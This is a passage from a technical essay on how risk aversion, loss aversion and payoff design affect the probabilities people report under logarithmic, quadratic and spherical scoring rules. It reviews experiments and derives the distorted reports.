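Jensen and Peterson's subjects therefore responded to steepness, which an ideal agent would ignore. Later work using only the quadratic rule supports this. Armantier and Treich (2013) asked subjects about events whose probabilities they could work out, and varied the stakes. Reports were closest to the true probabilities when payoffs were hypothetical, further away with low stakes and furthest with high stakes, although hypothetical payoffs also produced the most scattered answers.

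The bets in Jensen and Peterson's lists reveal a probability only if people choose the bet with the highest expected value. Seghers, Fryback and Goodman (1973) tested that assumption in *Relative Variance Preferences in a Choice-Among-Bets Paradigm*. They gave 12 people lists of seven bets that met the requirements of a proper rule. All the bets in a list had the same stated odds, and a roulette wheel decided the outcomes. The possible win and the possible loss both grew from the first bet to the seventh. In two sessions the subjects played their chosen bets for real money, and in two others they only ranked the bets.

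Only three of the 12 participants tended to choose the bet with the highest expected value both with and without real money. The choices of the other nine fit simple preferences about how much to risk, such as staying at the small end of the list whatever the odds. Everyone knew the odds, so there was hardly any doubt about what they believed, yet reading those nine participants' choices as probabilities would have given wrong answers. The experiment shows that reports can differ from beliefs, though it did not compare one standard rule with another.

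Jensen and Peterson's result therefore doesn't show that people reported honestly under all three rules, because the subjects could have distorted their reports to a similar degree under each. It also doesn't directly contradict Palfrey and Wang, whose students had to form their own judgments about strangers' behaviour. Jensen and Peterson gave their subjects the probability, so their experiment would not have revealed a difference that arises while people are forming a belief.

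### Bolder reports under the logarithmic rule

In another kind of experiment, subjects have to calculate the right probability themselves from the evidence they receive. Typically, the experimenter picks one of two containers at random and shows a series of draws from it. Suppose one holds 70% red balls and the other 30%, with the rest white. If the draws include four more reds than whites, the probability that they came from the mostly red container is about 97% by Bayes' theorem. People often give a much lower figure, say 80%, and psychologists call this conservatism.

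Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found conservatism in most conditions across three experiments. When they varied the payoffs, the logarithmic rule produced less conservatism than the quadratic rule, so reports under the logarithmic rule moved further from the starting probability. Reports in the matching game stayed closer to one half.

Phillips and Edwards report that, surprisingly, estimates under the linear rule came nearest to Bayes' theorem, though with considerable overestimation. The linear rule rewards exaggeration, which in this task can offset the subjects' conservatism and bring their estimates close to the right number. In their table, Schlag and colleagues instead rank the logarithmic rule closest to Bayes' theorem and the linear rule second, but they too place the quadratic rule behind both. They also list a 1967 experiment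 by Schum and colleagues in which reports were closer to Bayes' theorem under the logarithmic rule than under the linear rule.

The direction may have reversed because the kinds of events differed. In the matching game, players chose Green between 43% and 56% of the time, so forecasters had little reason to go far from one half. If the correct probability is 60%, a report of 50% has an expected score loss of 0.03 under the logarithmic rule on the common scale, and 0.04 under the quadratic. When evidence can build up to near certainty, the correct probability might be 97%, and a report of 80% then loses 0.18 under the logarithmic rule and 0.11 under the quadratic. People who learn from their scores would therefore have more reason to give up conservatism under the logarithmic rule than under the quadratic when evidence can build up this way, but not in the matching game. This is a conjecture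 that fits the two results, and the experiments also differed in their subjects, instructions and stakes.

Phillips and Edwards also found that, under any rule, subjects learned more with payoffs than without them, and their estimates varied less from person to person. Other comparisons of paid and unpaid reports have produced conflicting results. In Schlag and colleagues' table, Wang (2011) found that the quadratic rule gave more accurate and more extreme reports than simply asking, Hollard and colleagues (2010) found that it gave less accurate ones, and Fischer (1982) found no significant difference between the logarithmic rule and simply asking. Since results conflict even when the incentive is removed altogether, it is less surprising that they also conflict when one proper rule replaces another.

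### What the designs can detect

All of these experiments used weak incentives. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) argued that this is unavoidable with proper rules, because the expected score is nearly flat around its peak, so subjects lose little by reporting something slightly different from what they believe.

The matching game shows how little a small misreport can lower the expected score. Suppose a student believed that one colour had a 66% chance on all 35 occasions but reported 60% every time, a difference roughly equal to the average gap between reports under the two proper rules. Under the logarithmic rule, her expected loss over the whole game would have been about 0.12 points, whereas forecasting the correct colour at the 90% limit every time would have earned more than 33. Habit, rounding or a vague sense that one rule is dangerous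 could easily outweigh such a small loss.

An experiment needs many subjects when incentives are weak and people differ widely. If the standard errors from the matching game are typical, comparing 16 people with 16 others would detect a true difference of a little over 7 points about 80% of the time, and a difference of 3 points only about 20% of the time. A small experiment that finds no significant difference may therefore have missed an effect large enough to matter in practice.

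Testing the same person under several rules would remove much of this noise, but experience with the first rule may affect reports under the second. Seghers and colleagues handled a similar problem by varying the order, with some subjects playing for money first and others ranking the bets first. Palfrey and Wang kept each student under one rule throughout, which avoids this carry-over but means that every comparison between rules also compares different people.

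Because beliefs cannot be observed directly, every design also needs a benchmark for the reports. Telling subjects the odds comes closest to fixing what they believe, but people may treat stated odds differently from their own hunches. A probability calculated from Bayes' theorem is what a perfect reasoner would believe, but subjects who update too little may sincerely believe something else. Comparing reports with actual frequencies, as in the matching game, measures accuracy rather than honesty. Schlag and colleagues consider stated odds the least problematic benchmark, though they regard recovering those odds as necessary for a good method and perhaps not sufficient.

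Some larger data sets show how much the rule matters for grading, but not what people would have reported under another rule. Bickel took the exam answers of 1,030 Stanford students, who had assigned probabilities to multiple-choice options under the logarithmic rule, and rescored the same answers under the other two rules. The students' ranking hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.99 between the logarithmic rule and each of the others. Merkle and Steyvers' comparison of rankings has the same limitation.

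Comparing the boldness of forecasts on Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, which use different rules, isn't a fair test of the rules either, because forecasters choose which site to join and the sites have different questions. A clean test would randomly assign forecasters on one site to different rules. It could also include the spherical rule, which was used in only one of the experiments in Schlag and colleagues' table, Jensen and Peterson's.

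### What an explanation has to account for

In the matching game, the logarithmic group was cautious even in its moderate reports. The unlimited penalty near certainty therefore doesn't explain most of the gap, and neither does the one permitted report that could lose money. Chance differences between small groups may explain at least part of it.

Reports of exactly 50% were about equally common under all three rules, even the linear one, which gives no incentive to report 50%. The tendency to report 50% therefore seems to depend little on the shape of the rule.

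There is stronger evidence that a rule's steepness affects reports than that its shape does. Jensen and Peterson found an effect of steepness in the same experiment that showed no significant difference between the rules, and Armantier and Treich found one using only the quadratic rule. Larger payoffs made reports more conservative, or moved them further from the true probabilities, even though subjects had more to gain from getting the answer right.

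Forecasters reported more cautiously under the logarithmic rule than under the quadratic rule in one task, and more boldly in another. If both results are real, the logarithmic rule has no fixed effect on caution, and we need to explain how its effect depends on the event, the stakes and the forecaster's existing beliefs.

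## How risk aversion moves the report

Risk aversion is the oldest explanation for why people's reports differ from their beliefs. A risk-averse forecaster can narrow the gap between her score if it rains and her score if it stays dry by reporting a probability of rain closer to one half. How far she moves her report depends on how risk-averse she is and on the size of the gap, which varies with the scoring rule and the stakes.

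### The general formula

Suppose the forecaster maximises expected utility instead of expected score. Her utility u(S) rises with her score S, but each extra point is worth less to her than the one before, so the marginal utility u′(S) falls as S rises. With belief p, she chooses r to maximise

p u(S₁(r)) + (1 − p) u(S₀(r)).

At her best report the slope is zero:

p u′(S₁) S₁′(r) + (1 − p) u′(S₀) S₀′(r) = 0.

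For a proper rule, S₁′(r) = (1 − r)w(r) and S₀′(r) = −r w(r). The weight w(r) appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × u′(S₁)/u′(S₀).

Her reported odds of rain equal the odds she believes multiplied by the ratio of an extra point's value to her if it rains to its value if it stays dry. If she reports a probability above one half, she scores better when it rains, so an extra point is worth less to her if it rains than if it stays dry. The multiplier is then below 1, so her report is less extreme than her belief. At a belief of exactly one half, all three rules give her the same score either way, and she reports honestly.

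The rule now affects her choice only through the two scores S₁ and S₀. If two rules give the same scores at some report, that report is equally attractive to her under both, even if their weights there differ sharply.

According to Bickel, Winkler and Murphy found in 1970 that under the quadratic rule, risk-averse forecasters move their reports towards one half and risk-seeking forecasters move theirs towards 0 or 1. A year later they calculated that a forecaster with a particular quadratic utility function and a belief of 0.9 would lower her report by 0.2593, to about 0.64. The formula above implies that an extra point is worth about five times as much to her after a bad forecast as after a good one. The distortion can therefore be large, but only if the value of an extra point differs greatly between the two outcomes.

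### Exponential utility

To compare the rules, we need a specific utility function. A common choice is exponential utility, u(S) = −e^(−S/R), where S is the score and R is the forecaster's risk tolerance, in the same units. A forecaster with this utility is roughly indifferent between taking and refusing a bet with an even chance of winning R or losing R/2. A smaller R means stronger risk aversion.

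The marginal utility is proportional to e^(−S/R), so taking logarithms of the general formula gives

ln(r/(1 − r)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) − (S₁(r) − S₀(r))/R.

The forecaster lowers her reported log-odds by the gap between her two scores, divided by her risk tolerance. If we treat her report as a bet, this gap is the number of contracts she holds.

For a logarithmic rule that pays b ln x plus a constant, the gap is b times the log-odds of the report. Collecting the terms gives an exact solution:

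ln(r/(1 − r)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (1 + b/R).

The forecaster divides her log-odds by 1 + b/R, whatever her belief. On the common scale, b is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44.

The other two rules leave r on both sides, so we have to solve for it numerically. On the common scale the equations are

quadratic: ln(r/(1 − r)) + 4(2r − 1)/R = ln(p/(1 − p))

spherical: ln(r/(1 − r)) + 3.41(2r − 1)/(R√(r² + (1 − r)²)) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

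The solutions for several beliefs are:

| Belief | Risk tolerance R | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.586 | 0.570 | 0.562 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.711 | 0.680 | 0.665 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.868 | 0.854 | 0.857 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.872 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.982 | 0.985 | 0.986 |

With a belief of 0.9 and R = 1, the forecaster reports between 0.66 and 0.71, depending on the rule. With R = 10, she reports about 0.87 under all three rules. Only the ratio of the scores to R matters in these equations, so lowering R from 10 to 1 has the same effect as holding R fixed and multiplying every payment by ten. Raising the stakes this much lowers her report by 0.16 to 0.21, while changing the rule moves it by at most 0.05, which fits the steepness effect that Jensen and Peterson found.

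### Which rule distorts least?

The logarithmic rule produces the least hedging in most of these cases, even though its penalty is unlimited. Bickel found the same pattern over a wide range of risk tolerances, and for questions with up to eight possible answers. The pattern arises because the logarithmic rule has less weight near one half than the others, which makes the gap between the two scores smaller for a forecaster who reports 0.7 or 0.8. Its gap is smaller than the spherical rule's up to a report of about 0.885, and smaller than the quadratic rule's up to about 0.904. Above both points, the unlimited penalty makes its gap the largest of the three, and the logarithmic rule causes the most hedging. A very risk-averse forecaster rarely reports probabilities that high. With R = 1, she needs a belief above 0.99 before she would report 0.9 under any of the rules.

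This ranking depends on the common scale, which makes the quadratic and spherical rules steeper than their textbook formulas. If an experimenter instead pays one dollar per point under the textbook formulas, a forecaster with a belief of 0.9 and a risk tolerance of one dollar reports 0.75 under the logarithmic rule, 0.81 under the spherical and 0.82 under the quadratic. The logarithmic report is now the furthest from the forecaster's belief.

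An experimenter could instead allow reports from 1% to 99% and give all three rules the same gap between the best and worst payments. If that gap is 3.92, the quadratic rule's gap on the common scale, an agent with R = 1 reports 0.77 under the logarithmic rule, 0.68 under the quadratic and 0.65 under the spherical. The logarithmic report is further above the other two than it is on the common scale.

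Bickel acknowledges that the ranking doesn't hold under every normalisation, but finds it hard to justify one that gives different rules different scores for ignorance or for perfect knowledge. Matching those scores is a sensible way to compare formulas, but an experimenter with a fixed budget or a limit on losses has other things to match. The logarithmic rule's advantage therefore depends on the normalisation as well as its shape.

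Bickel also concludes that the distortion should usually be small. For a yes/no question under the logarithmic rule, the largest reduction stays below 0.03 as long as b is less than about 14% of the forecaster's risk tolerance. For someone with a risk tolerance of $10,000, that limit is about $1,400, at which point full confidence in the right answer would pay about $970 more than a report of one half. Few experiments pay close to that much. Bickel adds in a footnote that real people may distort their reports more than this.

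### The matching game again

We can also use the formula to test Palfrey and Wang's view that risk aversion is an unlikely reason for the more cautious reports under their logarithmic rule. That rule paid 1 + 0.45 ln x and their quadratic rule paid 1 − (1 − x)², before conversion to dollars. The conversion doesn't affect the comparison if we measure risk tolerance in the same units as the score.

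These payments are not on the common scale, but they happen to produce similar gaps between the good and bad scores. At a report of 70%, the gap is 0.38 under the logarithmic rule and 0.40 under the quadratic rule. The predicted reports below come from the general formula, not from Palfrey and Wang, and cover exponential utility and two other utility functions.

| Utility of score S | Belief 0.7: logarithmic | Belief 0.7: quadratic | Belief 0.9: logarithmic | Belief 0.9: quadratic |
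|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, R = 1 | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.820 | 0.825 |
| Exponential, R = 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.570 | 0.687 | 0.680 |
| Logarithmic, ln S | 0.624 | 0.624 | 0.773 | 0.784 |
| Quadratic, −(2 − S)² | 0.653 | 0.649 | 0.841 | 0.843 |

Reports under the two rules never differ by more than about one percentage point, and in several cases the logarithmic rule produces the more extreme report. The gap between the two groups of students was 6.2 points. Ordinary smooth risk aversion therefore doesn't explain the gap, unless the students in the logarithmic group happened to be much more risk averse than the others.

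Risk aversion fits the opposite result somewhat better. Phillips and Edwards found more extreme reports under the logarithmic rule than under the quadratic, and risk aversion predicts that order for most beliefs when both rules are on the common scale. But the predicted difference is only a few points even for a very risk-averse person, and it would depend on how Phillips and Edwards scaled their payments.

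### When larger payments make hedging worse

Under exponential utility, larger payments always cause more hedging, but under other utility functions they can cause less. In *Eliciting Beliefs*, the working paper for their 2013 article, Armantier and Treich (2010) show that the direction depends on relative risk aversion, −S u″(S)/u′(S), where S is the agent's income from the task. Relative risk aversion measures aversion to gambles that are a fixed fraction of that income.

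Larger payments make the agent richer, which may make a given risk easier to bear, but they also make the risk itself larger. If relative risk aversion rises with income, the second effect outweighs the first and reports move towards one half. If it falls, reports move away from one half. If it is constant, the two effects cancel and the size of the payments does not affect the report. These results hold for every proper rule whose two scores are equal at one half.

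Suppose the agent's relative risk aversion is a constant γ. Under the plain spherical rule, the ratio of the two scores equals the reported odds, r/(1 − r), so she divides her log-odds by 1 + γ, just as an agent with exponential utility divides hers by 1 + b/R under the logarithmic rule. With γ = 0.5 and a belief of 0.9, she reports 0.81, whether the top payment is $1 or $1,000.

To test which case describes real people, Armantier and Treich ran an experiment in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, in June 2009, where a favourable exchange rate let them offer large rewards. They recruited 301 current and former university students and split them into seven groups of at least 41. Each person judged 30 events that depended on two ten-sided dice and had probabilities from 3% to 90%. For each event, they chose one of 149 rows in a table of payments. The rows followed the quadratic rule, but the instructions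 did not mention probabilities or beliefs. At the end, one event determined everyone's pay.

The control group could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. A second group could earn ten times as much, slightly more than a graduate's monthly starting salary. A third group saw the larger payments but knew they were hypothetical, and received a flat 3,000 francs. The other four groups had the control group's payments plus either a bonus if the event occurred or a chance to bet on it.

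Armantier and Treich fitted a curve to each group's reports. One parameter gives the probability at which the average report is correct, and another gives the slope of the curve at that point. Honest reports would have a slope of 1, and a flatter curve means more hedging. For events with simple odds, they found:

| Group | Theory: correct at | Estimate: correct at | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
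| Tenfold payments | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Hypothetical payments | no prediction | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs if the event occurs | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Bonus of 8,000 francs if the event occurs | always too low | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Side bet that returns double | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Side bet that returns four times the stake | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The fitted curves imply that, for an event with a 90% chance, people reported about 84% in the control group, 67% with tenfold payments and 88% with hypothetical ones. Raising payments tenfold changed reports more than switching between proper rules did in any of the experiments above. This rules out constant relative risk aversion for the average subject, because under it tenfold payments would have had no effect.

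Exponential utility doesn't fit well either. A subject would need a risk tolerance of about 4,900 francs, or $11, to report 84% in the control group. With that tolerance, tenfold payments would have lowered the report to about 61%, a larger drop than the one observed. An $11 risk tolerance is also implausibly small for someone making decisions about their whole wealth. Bickel's reassuring calculation assumed a tolerance of thousands of dollars, so it doesn't show how much people will hedge in an experiment if they treat the payment as a separate gamble.

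Some of the hedging came from the difficulty of the arithmetic rather than from the payments. Each person also judged events that had the same probabilities but were harder to calculate, such as the sum of two dice falling in a certain range. In the control group, the slope fell from 0.74 for the simple events to 0.49 for the sums. Under expected utility there should be no difference, because the odds and payments were identical. Armantier and Treich suggest that people treated the harder odds as if they were unknown and disliked that too. Miscalculation may also have contributed, since people ranked the sums in the wrong order more often.

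### Outside stakes and side bets

A forecaster may already stand to gain or lose from the event. If she receives an extra amount Δ when it rains, her marginal utility in rain becomes u′(S₁ + Δ). With exponential utility and the logarithmic rule, the best report satisfies

ln(r/(1 − r)) = (ln(p/(1 − p)) − Δ/R) / (1 + b/R).

On the common scale with R = 1, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.5 and gains one extra point if it rains reports 0.40. The lower report insures her against dry weather, because it earns a better score if she misses the bonus. The bonus lowers reports across the whole scale, whereas ordinary hedging pulls them toward 0.5, so the bonus can bring some reports closer to what the forecaster believes. Someone who believes 0.2 would report 0.36 without the bonus and 0.27 with it.

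Armantier and Treich found that subjects reported lower probabilities when they were paid a bonus, and lower still when the bonus was larger. The drop occurred mainly for likely events and was smaller than the theory predicts. With the 8,000-franc bonus, a risk-averse subject should have understated every probability, but the average subject still overstated those below 39%.

Side bets have a stranger effect. Suppose the forecaster can also stake money on rain and win k for each unit she stakes. At her best stake, the gain from one more unit in rain balances the loss in dry weather, so p k u′ in rain equals (1 − p) u′ in dry weather. Her best report must also satisfy p(1 − r) u′ in rain = (1 − p) r u′ in dry weather. Both conditions can hold only if k = (1 − r)/r, or

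r = 1/(1 + k).

Her belief no longer appears in the formula. The side bet lets her buy contracts on rain at a price of 1/(1 + k), and reporting r to the scoring rule amounts to buying further contracts at prices that rise towards r. She has no reason to pay more through the scoring rule than she would through the bet, so she reports the bet's price and acts on her belief through the size of her stake. The result holds for any proper rule and any smooth risk-averse utility, as long as her stake is above zero and below the maximum allowed. A risk-averse forecaster who can trade freely on a prediction market should therefore report the market price, even if she thinks it is wrong.

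The subjects in Burkina Faso could stake up to 2,000 francs. They staked more on likely events and reported lower probabilities for them than the control group did, as a hedger would. But their reports still rose with the true probability, with slopes of about one half, whereas the theory predicts a flat line for anyone who staked part of the money. Many of them also staked money on very unlikely events. The subjects seem to have noticed that the two decisions were connected without working out the best combination.

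### Correcting the reports

If we know how a forecaster's utility depends on money, we can adjust the payments in advance to cancel its effect. Bickel credits Winkler with observing that paying u⁻¹(S) instead of the score S makes a proper rule proper again, because the forecaster's utility from the payment is then the score itself. For someone whose utility from a payment y is 1 − e^(−y), paying −ln(1 − S/2) gives a utility of S/2. Under the quadratic rule on the common scale, a correct report of 0.9 would then pay 0.65 instead of 0.96, and a wrong one would cost 0.75 instead of 2.24. However, we rarely know a person's utility function, and a formula designed for one person distorts another's reports.

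A second approach keeps the payments unchanged and corrects the reports afterwards. In *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) first had 21 people judge whether a series of coin tosses came from a fair coin. They then had the same people choose among 21 gambles with known odds. The gambles had the same payments as 21 possible reports under the quadratic rule. If a person chose the gamble for a report of 70% when the odds were 80%, the researchers treated that person's reports of 70% in the first task as beliefs of 80%. They joined nine such choices with straight lines to draw a correction curve for each person.

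The method doesn't require a utility function. It also corrects for probability weighting, the tendency to act on a known probability as though it were higher or lower. It fails for people whose curves slope downwards anywhere, so the researchers dropped three of the 21 participants.

For the rest, corrected and raw reports differed by only 3.6 percentage points on average, in no consistent direction, and the correction moved the mean report only from 60.8% to 60.3%. The most a person could earn on one judgment was 1.25 guilders, about 56 US cents, so this is good evidence that risk aversion need not distort reports much when stakes are low.

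Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues' *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (2009) developed the approach into a general method that also covers theories of choice other than expected utility. Their experiment applied it to statements people could only guess at, such as whether snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861. The method assumes that people distort such guesses in the same way as known odds. Armantier and Treich question this because their subjects' curves depended on how hard the odds were to work out. In their control-group estimates, correcting a report of 75% gives a probability of about 81% using the simple dice events and about 89% using the sums.

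Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, took a third approach and estimated risk attitudes and beliefs together. In the week before the 2008 US presidential election, they recruited 140 students at the University of Central Florida. Each student made 45 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $100 and reported several beliefs, also for up to $100. Half of the students reported under a quadratic rule and half under the linear rule. The researchers then looked for the utility function and beliefs that best explained both the lottery choices and the reports.

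The lottery choices showed relative risk aversion rising from about 0.3 for tiny prizes to 0.81 at $100, which agrees with the effect of larger payments in Burkina Faso. The corrections were large for the events that people thought either likely or unlikely:

| Event | Average report | Corrected, expected utility | Corrected, with probability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama wins | 71% | 80% | 93% |
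| Winner leads the popular vote by 5 points or more | 59% | 62% | 65% |
| Winner leads the popular vote by 10 points or more | 28% | 18% | 5% |

The Iowa prediction market put Obama's chance at about 85% that week, so the corrected figures are more plausible than the raw 71%. But the two corrections, which rest on different theories, differ by 13 percentage points for the same reports. The choice of scoring rule made less difference, with students reporting an average of 69% under the quadratic rule and 74% under the linear rule. Correction also adds uncertainty, because risk attitudes are estimated imprecisely. For the 5-point lead, allowing for this raised the standard error of the estimated belief from 5.4 to 7.9 percentage points.

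### Do corrected reports agree?

If we correct the reports using the right utility function, the general formula recovers the same belief from each rule. For the forecaster with R = 1 who reported 0.711, 0.680 and 0.665 under the three rules, it recovers 0.9 every time. If we wrongly assume R = 2, the corrected beliefs are 0.825, 0.814 and 0.809, which are much closer together than the raw reports but still well below 0.9. Agreement between rules is therefore weak evidence that a correction has found the true belief.

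Andersen and colleagues report no significant difference between the quadratic and linear rules after correction, and suggest using the linear rule because it is easier to explain. Their raw averages make this result harder to interpret. Under the linear rule, a risk-averse agent's best report satisfies u′(S₀)/u′(S₁) = p/(1 − p), and unless she is very risk averse, she should report a more extreme probability than under the quadratic rule. With the average risk attitudes they estimated under expected utility, someone who believed Obama had an 80% chance should have reported about 93% under the linear rule and 72% under the quadratic. The actual average reports for Obama were only five points apart, and those for the other events were almost identical.

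The study's model allows for random errors, which could have pulled the linear reports towards the middle, and the students' beliefs and risk attitudes varied. Even so, the students responded much less to the change of rule than a typical risk-averse agent would have. The comparison also does not show whether corrected reports would agree across proper rules, because the linear rule is improper and no group used the logarithmic or spherical rule.

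## Safe reports, loss aversion and misunderstood incentives

Under the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules, a forecaster who reports a one-half chance of rain gets the same score whether it rains or stays dry. Any other report makes her score depend on the weather. People choose this safe report of one half much more often than their beliefs justify. When Offerman and colleagues asked 93 people to report known probabilities under the quadratic rule, 15.3% of the reports were exactly one half, although accurate reporting would have produced 5%.

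### Why people stop at exactly one half

Smooth risk aversion pulls reports towards one half but wouldn't make them cluster at exactly one half. A risk-averse forecaster should report exactly one half only if she believes the probability is one half.

Suppose she believes 0.6 and considers raising her report from 0.50 to 0.51. Under the quadratic rule on the common scale, she gains 0.0396 if it rains and loses 0.0404 if it doesn't, for an expected gain of about 0.008. If she halves the step, the expected gain roughly halves, but the expected gain she needs to accept the risk falls to about a quarter. So some small step is always worth taking, however much she dislikes risk.

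A loss-averse person, by contrast, minds a loss more than she enjoys a gain of the same size, even when both are tiny. If losses count 2.4 times as much as gains, the same step is worth 0.6 × 0.0396 − 2.4 × 0.4 × 0.0404, or about −0.015. Halving the step roughly halves both terms, so however small the step, it is unattractive, and she reports one half.

This explanation needs a point from which to measure losses. Experimenters usually pay amounts above zero, so someone who measured from zero would never see a loss. In a model that Palley published in 2015, the agent measures from her own expectation, E. She settles on the value of E at which her possible gain and her possible loss balance. In the simplest version, for a report above one half,

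p(S₁ − E) = λ(1 − p)(E − S₀),

where λ is the weight she puts on losses. Solving for E gives

E = (pS₁ + λ(1 − p)S₀) / (p + λ(1 − p)),

and she picks the report with the highest E. With a belief of 0.7 and λ = 2.4, an honest report under the quadratic rule gives E = −0.17. A report of one half gives E = 0, so she prefers it.

The formula for E is also the expected score of an ordinary forecaster whose odds of rain are p/(1 − p) divided by λ. Under a proper rule, the loss-averse forecaster therefore reports those reduced odds if they still favour rain, and one half otherwise. The same reasoning applies in reverse to unlikely events, so she reports one half for every belief between 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 2.4, this flat region runs from 0.29 to 0.71, and she reports beliefs of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 as 0.63, 0.79 and 0.98.

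This result is the same for every proper rule whose safe report is one half. Palley's full model also allows people to become less sensitive to gains and losses as they grow, and to overweight small probabilities. Those features change how far the odds shrink, but E is still a weighted average of the two scores, so the three rules still produce the same report. Multiplying all the payments by ten doesn't change the report either.

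The model fits Palfrey and Wang's finding that about 30% of reports were exactly 50% under each of their rules, since even the linear rule has the same flat region. But it can't explain why their quadratic group gave bolder reports than their logarithmic group outside that region, or why tenfold payments in Burkina Faso increased hedging so much.

### Making the losses smaller

If losses feel λ times as bad as equal gains feel good, an experimenter can divide the negative scores by λ. In the simple model the two factors cancel, so agents again do best by reporting their true beliefs. In the full model, the best divisor is about 3.7, based on published estimates of how people on average treat gains, losses and probabilities.

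An experiment at the University of Amsterdam tested this adjusted quadratic rule on 183 students. Each student judged the probabilities of 20 events, such as a randomly drawn number falling in a stated range, and could calculate each probability exactly. One group faced the ordinary quadratic rule, which paid between €3 and €15 and guaranteed €12 for a report of 50%. Other groups faced a moderate divisor, the large divisor of about 3.7, or a divisor fitted to each person.

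| Rule | Students | Reports of exactly 50% | The same, when the truth was 45% or 55% | Average shift towards 50%, in points | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quadratic | 45 | 39.8% | 62.2% | 12.0 | 12.9 |
| Moderate divisor | 42 | 23.5% | 39.3% | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| Large divisor | 46 | 10.1% | 22.8% | −1.0 | 7.9 |
| Individual divisor | 50 | 16.0% | 24.0% | 3.9 | 9.4 |

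Honest students would have reported a probability of 50% only 5% of the time. Under the ordinary rule, students reported it eight times as often. The large divisor removed most of this excess and all of the average shift. This result is useful to someone who wants usable probabilities without first measuring each person's attitudes.

The experiment is weaker evidence that loss aversion caused the hedging. To set individual divisors, the experimenters had each student choose one of 12 coin-flip gambles with different possible losses. If loss aversion was the cause, these personal divisors should have worked best, but they did no better than the common one. A single choice may be too crude a measure of loss aversion. But the choices also suggest that the model overestimates caution. It predicts that anyone with a λ above 1.22 will report 50% when the true probability is 45% or 55%. Of the 50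 students who chose gambles, 43 picked one that implied a λ of about 1.5 or more, yet under the ordinary rule only 62% of the reports for those events were 50%.

A smaller penalty also gives everyone a reason to report more extreme probabilities, whatever made them cautious. A risk-neutral student who believed 0.6 should have reported about 0.85 under the large divisor. The averages may therefore be near-perfect partly because some students' exaggeration offset others' caution.

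### Paying in chances instead of money

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, took a different approach and changed what the score buys. For a yes/no event, their rule works as follows:

1. The forecaster reports r.
2. When the outcome is known, the experimenter computes the squared error, which is (1 − r)² if it rained and r² if it didn't.
3. The experimenter draws a number at random between 0 and 1.
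4. The forecaster wins a fixed prize if the squared error is below that number. Otherwise she gets a smaller prize, nothing or a penalty.

Her chance of winning is 1 minus the squared error, which is the quadratic score itself. Because only two payments are possible, her expected utility is

u(lose) + [u(win) − u(lose)] × (chance of winning).

The utilities of winning and losing are fixed, so she does best by maximising her chance of winning, whatever her attitude to risk. That chance is her expected quadratic score, which is highest when she reports her belief. A forecaster who believes 0.8 and reports it wins with a probability of 96% if it rains and 36% if it doesn't, or 84% overall. If she reports 0.7, those probabilities are 91% and 51%, or 83% overall.

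The argument holds for anyone who prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one, even if they don't maximize expected utility. Hossain and Okui show that it also holds under prospect theory, the standard model of loss aversion, if winning feels like a gain and losing does not. There is also no longer a safe payment, because a report of one half guarantees a 75% chance of the prize rather than a sum of money.

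A chance must lie between 0 and 1, so this construction needs a score with an upper and a lower limit. The quadratic and spherical scores have both. Healy notes that the logarithmic score can't be rescaled to fit, because it has no lower limit.

An experimenter could restrict reports to between 1% and 99% and rescale the logarithmic scores to run from 0 to 1, but the incentives become weak. A forecaster who believes 0.8 but reports 0.5 lowers her chance of winning by 9 percentage points under the binarized quadratic rule and by about 12 under the spherical rule. Under the rescaled logarithmic rule she lowers it by about 4, or only 3 if the limits are 0.1% and 99.9%. Wider limits allow larger penalties for near-certain reports that turn out wrong, which leaves less of the scale for differences between other reports.

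Capping the penalty without restricting the reports is worse. If every wrong report above 99% gives zero chance of winning, a forecaster who believes the probability is 98% does slightly better by reporting 100%. The usual remedy for risk aversion therefore can't be used with the logarithmic rule without either limiting the reports or giving some forecasters a reason to misreport.

Hossain and Okui tested their rule on 153 students at Hokkaido University. The students knew how many balls of each colour an urn contained, practised for ten rounds, and then made one paid prediction under the quadratic rule and one under the binarized rule. Their reports were closer to the true probability under the binarized rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, obtained the same result in a near replication that assigned each rule to a separate group. Neither comparison establishes how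 honest the reports were.

### What happened when people saw the payoffs

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule by varying how much people knew about it. They showed students at the University of Pittsburgh a red urn and a blue urn and told them the chance that a random draw would select the red one, such as three in ten. They then asked for that chance, so a student only had to repeat the number. Each student did this for ten rounds and could win $8 on each guess that counted for payment.

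All the students were told that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. The main group, called Information, also saw the exact chances of winning for any report they were considering. A second group saw the same display and had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. The No Information group saw no payoff numbers. The Feedback group saw the chance of winning that their reports had earned only at the end of each round. The Description group was told how the experimenters would settle the prize but was not shown the chances of winning.

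Danz and colleagues counted any report that differed from the stated probability as false. The last two columns show where the false reports lay when that probability was not 50%.

| Group | False reports, all | Stated chance was 50% | Stated chance was not 50% | Moved towards 50% | Moved towards the nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
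| Calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| No Information | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
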